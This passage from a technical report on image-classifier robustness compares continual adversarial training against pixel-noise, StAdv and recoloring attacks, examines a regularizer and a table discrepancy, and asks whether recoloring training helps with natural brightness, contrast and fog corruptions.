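| Newest attack only, with regularizer | 90.5% | 27.4% | 25.8% | 69.3% | 19.2% | 4.2 |
| One attack per batch | 86.6% | 36.0% | 44.8% | 68.1% | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| One attack per batch, with regularizer | 87.6% | 36.4% | 58.5% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 3.4 |
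| Worst attack for each picture | 83.6% | 37.8% | 57.5% | 69.3% | 36.0% | 8.5 |

Training only on the newest attack makes the network less robust to the earlier ones. Its accuracy under StAdv was 54.5% right after the StAdv update, 11.2% after the L-infinity update and 3.9% after the recoloring update. The recoloring update raised accuracy under recoloring from 63.5% to 69.0% but lowered accuracy under L-infinity noise by 12 points. A defender who checked only the new attack and the clean accuracy would have missed the losses under the earlier attacks.

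The networks that kept training on the old attacks gained little from training on recoloring. The regularized network in the fourth row scored 72.2% under recoloring before the update, without ever having trained on it, and 72.4% afterwards. Its union accuracy fell slightly, from 35.5% to 34.9%.

Before that update, the network classified 35.68% of the test pictures correctly under all three of the other attacks, and 35.52% once recoloring was added. Recoloring therefore caused errors on only about 16 of the 10,000 test pictures that the network had classified correctly under the other three. A stronger recoloring search might find more, but recoloring as a separate attack adds almost nothing against a network that already resists noise and StAdv.

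None of the union figures covers an attacker who recolors a picture and then adds noise. Laidlaw and Feizi's 2019 tests are still the main evidence on that combined attack.

The order of attacks also matters. In a second CIFAR-10 sequence, which began with L-infinity noise and ended with L2 noise, updating on the worst attack for each picture gave a union accuracy of 41.5%, compared with 37.4% from training on all four attacks from the start.

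This advantage over training from scratch is limited to CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, the sequence that ended with recoloring gave a union accuracy of 8.1% with the regularizer and 10.6% without it, compared with 18.7% for maximum training from scratch. On ImageNette, which has ten easy classes from ImageNet, the sequence gave 42.6% with the regularizer and 36.3% without it, compared with 55.3% for maximum training from scratch.

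### Limiting how far an attack moves the scores

The regularizer comes from the inequality about how far two attacks can move a network's class scores, $m_1(x)$ and $m_2(x)$. Dai and colleagues also prove a version for the union:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{union}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} \;\le\; \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(m_1(x_i)+m_2(x_i)\big) + D.$$

If the loss changes by at most $M$ for each unit that the scores move, then the worst altered copy of $x_i$ can raise the loss by at most $M$ times the distance its scores move. That distance is at most $m_1(x_i)$ if the first attack made the copy and at most $m_2(x_i)$ if the second did, so the sum covers both cases. The larger of the two would also be enough, which matters when there are many attacks. With 10,000 pictures and 95% confidence, the sampling allowance $D$ is about 1.4% of the largest possible loss.

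The inequality applies to a smooth training loss but not to the error rate. Dai and colleagues note that the error rate is bounded, as the theorem requires, but it jumps from 0 to 1 when the top class changes, so no finite $M$ works for it. The inequality also limits only the gap between attacked and clean performance, which is zero even for a useless network that gives every picture the same scores.

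With $g$ for the network's scores and $m$ pictures in a batch, the regularized training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'}\|g(x')-g(x_i)\|_2,$$

where $x'$ ranges over the pictures that the chosen attack allows. TRADES has a similar term but compares probabilities instead of scores. Finding the maximum exactly would take a second full attack on every picture, so Dai and colleagues use a single step.

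In a test of this inequality, an L2-trained network was updated on StAdv for 25 epochs. The gap between union loss and clean loss changed along with how far the scores moved, and both stayed lower with a regularizer. In the four-attack sequence, the regularizer raised union accuracy by 5.5 points when the update used one attack per batch. This regularized update came within about a point of the update that runs every attack and took well under half the time.

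### Two recoloring scores for the same kind of network

In the 2025 paper, one L2-trained network scores 44.94% under recoloring and a near-identical one scores 33.69%. The first figure comes from the tables on the attack sequence and the second from the tables comparing twelve attacks. The paper describes the same test for both, 20 steps at a bound of 0.06, and doesn't explain the difference.

Another pair of rows suggests that the tests did differ. Both sets of tables include a network trained on L-infinity noise with the regularizer at $\lambda = 0.5$, and the matching figures strongly suggest that it is one and the same network:

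| Test | Attack-sequence table | Twelve-attack table |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.18% | 83.18% |
| L-infinity noise | 51.49% | 51.47% |
| L2 noise | 58.15% | 58.21% |
| StAdv | 34.78% | 19.50% |
| Recoloring | 58.15% (printed), 68.66% (from the average) | 61.02% |

The recoloring figure in the sequence table must be a misprint, because it repeats the L2 figure beside it. The same row gives 53.27% as the average over the four attacks, and that average requires a recoloring accuracy of

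$$4 \times 53.27 - 51.49 - 34.78 - 58.15 = 68.66.$$

The noise results agree almost exactly, but StAdv and recoloring were stronger in the twelve-attack table, by 15.3 and 7.6 points. Only these two attacks have a smoothness penalty. A different penalty weight might explain the gap, since it would change their results without affecting the noise results, but this is a guess.

This probably accounts for much of the 11-point gap between the L2-trained networks. Without the regularizer, the L-infinity-trained networks differ in the same direction, at 62.48% and 56.27%. Recoloring results can therefore be compared within one set of tables but not across sets. The figures of 68% to 72% from the attack sequence would probably be several points lower under the stricter test.

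### Random noise in place of an attack

Under the stricter test, Dai and colleagues report their highest accuracies against a recoloring attack the network wasn't trained on when they use the regularizer that takes less compute, which adds random noise to the image. They tested it with Gaussian and uniform noise.

| Training on L-infinity noise | Clean accuracy | L-infinity noise | StAdv | Recoloring | Union of twelve attacks |
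|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 85.5% | 51.0% | 6.3% | 56.3% | 1.3% |
| Attack-based regularizer | 83.2% | 51.5% | 19.5% | 61.0% | 5.5% |
| Bell-curve noise | 80.7% | 46.1% | 34.6% | 70.5% | 6.3% |
| Even noise | 78.0% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 8.4% |

Both noise versions resist recoloring about as well as the network trained on recoloring. However, they lose 5 to 10 points of accuracy under L-infinity noise, the attack used in their training, and 5 to 8 points on clean images.

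Part of the gain may again come from the test, since small class scores give ReColorAdv's smoothness penalty more weight. The uniform noise runs from −2 to 2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise that large overwhelms the image and pushes the network toward small scores for every class. With uniform noise, the gains are largest against the two attacks that have such a penalty, at 36 points for StAdv and 14 for recoloring. Gains against the other attacks are no more than about 6 points.

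The noise regularizer also works only in the initial training. Dai and colleagues tried it in later updates on ImageNette, across 144 pairs of a first attack and a new one, and it lowered union accuracy for many pairs. The attack-based regularizer raised union accuracy for most pairs, by up to 8.7 points. A defender could therefore use random noise to prepare a network for unknown attacks, then switch to the attack-based regularizer once a new attack is known.

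## Does the training help with ordinary changes of light and color?

No published study appears to have tested whether training a network against ReColorAdv helps it cope with ordinary color changes, such as those caused by clouds, lamps and a camera's automatic settings. Evidence from similar networks suggests that the training would make the network's answers steadier under mild, uniform changes but would do little for most other changes that weather and cameras cause.

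### Which natural changes fit into one color function

When brightness, contrast, saturation or white balance changes, each pixel's new color depends on its old color and not on its position. (White balance is a camera's correction for the color of the light, mostly by scaling the red and blue channels.) A contrast change also uses the picture's average color, but the functional threat model allows this because the attacker can choose a new function for each picture.

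A function of color alone can't darken only part of an evenly colored surface, as a shadow does. When a tree's shadow falls across an evenly gray road, some pixels drop from 160 to 80 while others stay at 160. The same limit applies to spotlights and to fog that thickens with distance.

Raising red by 10% is a simple white-balance change:

$$f(R, G, B) = (1.1R,\; G,\; B), \qquad s(R, G, B) = (0.1R,\; 0,\; 0).$$

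$R$ is at most 1, so no pixel's color shifts by more than 0.1, which is within ReColorAdv's RGB cap. The change is also very smooth, because the shift grows by only about 0.004 per lattice cell until the brightest reds reach the maximum value.

The same change exceeds the CIELUV cap for some colors. It moves a medium gray of 128 by about 7.5 units of U and a light gray of 230 by about 13, while the paper's cap can be read as either 12 units or 3. Laidlaw and Feizi trained their networks in CIELUV, so even this mild change lies partly outside the range used in training.

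The RGB cap is small compared with outdoor changes in light. Brightening a medium gray by 0.1 takes about 50% more light, and doubling the light brightens it by 0.19. A camera with fixed exposure will record an even larger change when the sun comes out.

### Where the benchmark corruptions leave the cap

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard tests for natural changes, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of simulated damage, called corruptions, to ImageNet's validation pictures, at five severities each. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression).

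Only brightness and contrast are purely color functions. The software library yamle contains an adapted copy of the benchmark code, with these settings:

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness added, CIFAR-10-C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Brightness added, ImageNet-C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast kept, CIFAR-10-C | 75% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 15% |
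| Contrast kept, ImageNet-C | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The brightness corruption adds an amount set by the severity level to a pixel's largest channel, with the result limited to 1, and scales the other two channels in proportion. In CIFAR-10-C, this change stays within the RGB cap at severities 1 and 2 and exceeds it from severity 3. In ImageNet-C, it equals the cap at severity 1 and exceeds it from severity 2. In CIELUV, where the cap is 6 units of L, an increase of 0.1 moves a medium gray by about 10 units, so only severity 1 of CIFAR-10-C stays within the cap for nearly all grays.

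Lowering the contrast shifts a color value $c$ by $-(1-k)(c-m)$, where $m$ is the picture's average and $k$ is the share of contrast kept, so values farther from the average shift more. In a picture with an average of 0.5, severity 1 of CIFAR-10-C shifts only values below 0.1 or above 0.9 by more than the cap. At severity 2 the limits are 0.3 and 0.7, and most photographs have many pixels outside that range. At severity 1 of ImageNet-C, the limits are about 0.33 and 0.67.

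Saturation is one of four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for development. At severity 1 it cuts each color's saturation to 30% of its original value. This change stays within the cap only for colors whose largest and smallest channels differ by less than about 36 levels, such as the gray of a wall but not the red of a car.

Fog is partly a color function. The code adds a cloudy pattern that varies with position, then scales all values down by the same factor to keep them in range. In a picture whose brightest value is 1, this scaling reduces contrast to 83% of the original at the mildest setting in CIFAR-10-C and to 40% at the mildest setting in ImageNet-C.

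The contrast test in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses an even wider range, multiplying every pixel value by a random number between 0.1 and 1.9. Only factors from about 0.9 to 1.1, or about 12% of draws, keep a picture with the full range of shades within ReColorAdv's RGB cap.

### Measuring average damage

Where an attack test looks for the worst change to each picture, Hendrycks and Dietterich measure accuracy averaged over changes that ignore the network. Their summary score, the mean corruption error, divides a network's errors under each corruption by those of AlexNet and averages over the 15 corruptions. A second score counts only the errors that the corruption adds. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate at severity $s$ of corruption $c$, it is

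$$\text{relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)},$$

and its average over corruptions is the relative mCE. Lower is better.

Laidlaw and colleagues reported this relative score for PAT and for networks trained on pixel noise. They also trained networks against ReColorAdv for the same paper but left them out of the corruption tests. The table lists the reported scores beside each network's clean error.

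| Training | Clean error, CIFAR-10 | Weather | All 15 | Clean error, ImageNet-100 | Weather | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 1.03 | 1.59 | 10.9% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| L-infinity noise | 13.2% | 0.96 | 0.57 | 18.3% | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| L2 noise | 15.0% | 1.02 | 0.54 | 24.7% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| PAT, own distance | 17.6% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 27.4% | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 28.4% | 0.88 | 0.49 | 24.3% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

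Adversarial training clearly improves the overall scores, but most of the gain on CIFAR-10-C comes from noise and blur. On noise, the score falls from 1.72 to between 0.16 and 0.24. On the weather group, which includes brightness and fog, it barely changes. On ImageNet-100's weather group, every robust network did worse than the ordinary one, even though the score doesn't penalize their higher clean error.

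Subtracting clean error can make a network look better even if it is wrong more often. If a corruption added 20 points of error to the ordinary ImageNet-100 network and 12 points to the first PAT network, PAT would get the better relative score, but it would misclassify 39.4% of the corrupted pictures, compared with 30.9% for the ordinary network.

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports that a perceptual adversarial training (PAT) network from Laidlaw and colleagues was 45.2% accurate on corrupted ImageNet-100 pictures, while a smaller ordinary network was 47.5% accurate. On CIFAR-10-C, where Kireev and colleagues could tune the PAT bound for accuracy on corrupted pictures, PAT reached 80.6% and ordinary training 74.6%.

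Tuning the budget mattered even more for L-infinity training. A budget of 1/255 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 82.7%, while the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to lost clean accuracy, since a network that loses too much of it also does worse on corrupted pictures. This is mildly encouraging for recoloring training, which reduces clean accuracy only a little.

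Methods that simply vary the training pictures do at least as well. AugMix, which mixes several randomly edited versions of each picture, reached 86.6% in the same experiments, and 88.6% with an added term that rewards consistent answers. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) reports a mean corruption error on CIFAR-10-C of 23.54% for the best PAT variant, 10.90% for AugMix, and 7.83% for its own method.

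### Fog and contrast get worse

Fog and contrast, the corruptions closest to a color function, are among those that noise training handles worst. Kireev and colleagues found that L2 adversarial training improved average accuracy on each of the four corruption groups in CIFAR-10-C, but accuracy on fog and contrast fell under every training method they compared in that experiment. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported that L-infinity training on ImageNet sharply reduced robustness to corruptions, especially fog and contrast.

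A likely reason is that both corruptions shrink the differences between pixels. In the earlier example of the gray animal at 120 in front of the wall at 160, severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C's contrast corruption reduces the 40-level edge to 6 levels. A network trained against noise of 8 levels gives little weight to differences that small.

Recoloring training might not have this side effect, since its attacker can't add speckle to a flat area and can lower contrast a little. Whether it helps with the much larger contrast cuts in the benchmarks is an open question that recent work doesn't answer. For example, *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C by their average over 19 corruptions, which doesn't show the results for brightness and contrast separately.

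### Networks trained on simpler color changes

Hsiung and colleagues ran the closest test to the missing one. They trained an ImageNet network on their combined attacks, which mix color changes, rotation and pixel noise, then attacked it with one change at a time, searching for the worst setting for each picture. The attacker controls only one number, so these tests lie somewhere between an ordinary change of light and ReColorAdv.

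| Training | Unaltered | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 69.2% | 71.8% |
| L-infinity noise | 62.4% | 38.1% | 58.4% | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Combined changes | 60.0% | 51.0% | 58.1% | 57.7% | 58.1% |

The combined training made the network steadier. Brightness changes lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 6.9 for the ordinary network and 8.8 for the noise-trained one. But the ordinary network started 16 points higher than the one with combined training and stayed well ahead under changes in saturation, brightness and contrast. Under hue changes, which can turn a yellow bird blue, the two had about the same accuracy.

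Much of the lost clean accuracy probably comes from the noise in the training mixture, since noise training alone lowered clean accuracy by almost 14 points. A network trained only against recoloring could keep the steadiness without that loss. On ImageNet-100, the ReColorAdv-trained network was about as accurate on clean pictures as the ordinary one, so it might well be more accurate under mild color changes. The gain would be a few points at most if ordinary networks lose as little accuracy there as they do here.

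Some evidence suggests that training on color changes also helps with other kinds of change. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reports that training on pictures with altered saturation made classifiers more robust to other natural changes. Adversarial training didn't have this benefit on datasets whose classes look much alike.

### From the worst case to the average

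Suppose a network really did withstand every function in ReColorAdv's set $\mathcal{F}$ on a share $\rho$ of pictures. Natural changes inside $\mathcal{F}$ could then never push its accuracy below $\rho$, because an average can't be worse than the worst case. If only a share $q$ of natural changes lies inside $\mathcal{F}$, the guarantee shrinks to

$$\text{average accuracy} \;\ge\; q\,\rho.$$

On CIFAR-10-C, only the two mildest brightness settings, out of 75 combinations of corruption and severity, keep every pixel within the RGB cap, so $q = \tfrac{2}{75}$. Laidlaw and colleagues measured 65% accuracy under recoloring. Using that figure for $\rho$, the guaranteed average accuracy is $\tfrac{2}{75} \times 65\%$, or 1.7%, compared with the roughly 75% that an ordinary network already scores.

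We learn little from the guarantee even about changes inside the set. The ReColorAdv-trained network on ImageNet-100 kept 77% of its correct answers under attack, while Hsiung and colleagues' ordinary network kept 91% of its own under the worst brightness change. The datasets differ, but an ordinary network clearly doesn't need special training to keep more than 77% of its correct answers when the brightness changes.

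Training can still help with changes larger than those it used. Kireev and colleagues trained with an L2 budget of 0.1, and accuracy rose by almost 9 points on the benchmark's corruptions, which are about ten times that size. A network trained against recoloring could likewise improve on color changes far larger than its training limit.

Searching for the worst case also has an advantage over adding random changes of one fixed size. When Kireev and colleagues added random noise of a single strength to the training pictures, the network did best at close to that strength and worse on weaker noise. Leaving half of each batch unaltered fixed this and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. Training on random tints of one fixed strength could fail in the same way. Laidlaw and Feizi's training should be less prone to this, since its recolorings vary in strength and it leaves half of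 each batch unaltered.

The effect would be easy to measure, because the corrupted pictures can be downloaded and the test needs no attack. The test should report absolute accuracy for brightness, contrast and saturation separately. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions, and recoloring training comes close to doing so for these three, so a single average would mix changes the model had partly trained on with new ones. Good results might still not carry over to real changes, because the corruptions are synthetic. Kireev and colleagues cite earlier work in which such gains did not always transfer.

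### When color carries the answer

Training a network to ignore color changes can also make it worse at tasks that depend on color. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) uses a colored spotlight to attack robots that follow plain-language instructions using camera images. Training on indiscriminate color changes protected the robots in tasks where color didn't matter, but the same model did poorly when it had to tell colors apart to follow the instruction. A method called ChromaGuard, which separates changes of lighting from changes of color during training, matched that protection, with at least 67.5% of tasks completed under attack, and did much better on the color tasks. The original model often picked up objects of the wrong color even in normal light, so the training was not the only cause of these mistakes.

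The cap on color changes determines which distinctions a classifier is at risk of losing. Suppose two paints differ only in their red value, 180 for one and 150 for the other. An attacker with an RGB cap of 25 levels can shift both to 165, so no network can tell them apart under attack, and training against the attack pushes the network to ignore the difference. CIFAR-10's classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, don't depend on such fine differences, so the small loss of clean accuracy there doesn't show how much accuracy would drop in sorting fruit by ripeness or reading a chemical test strip.
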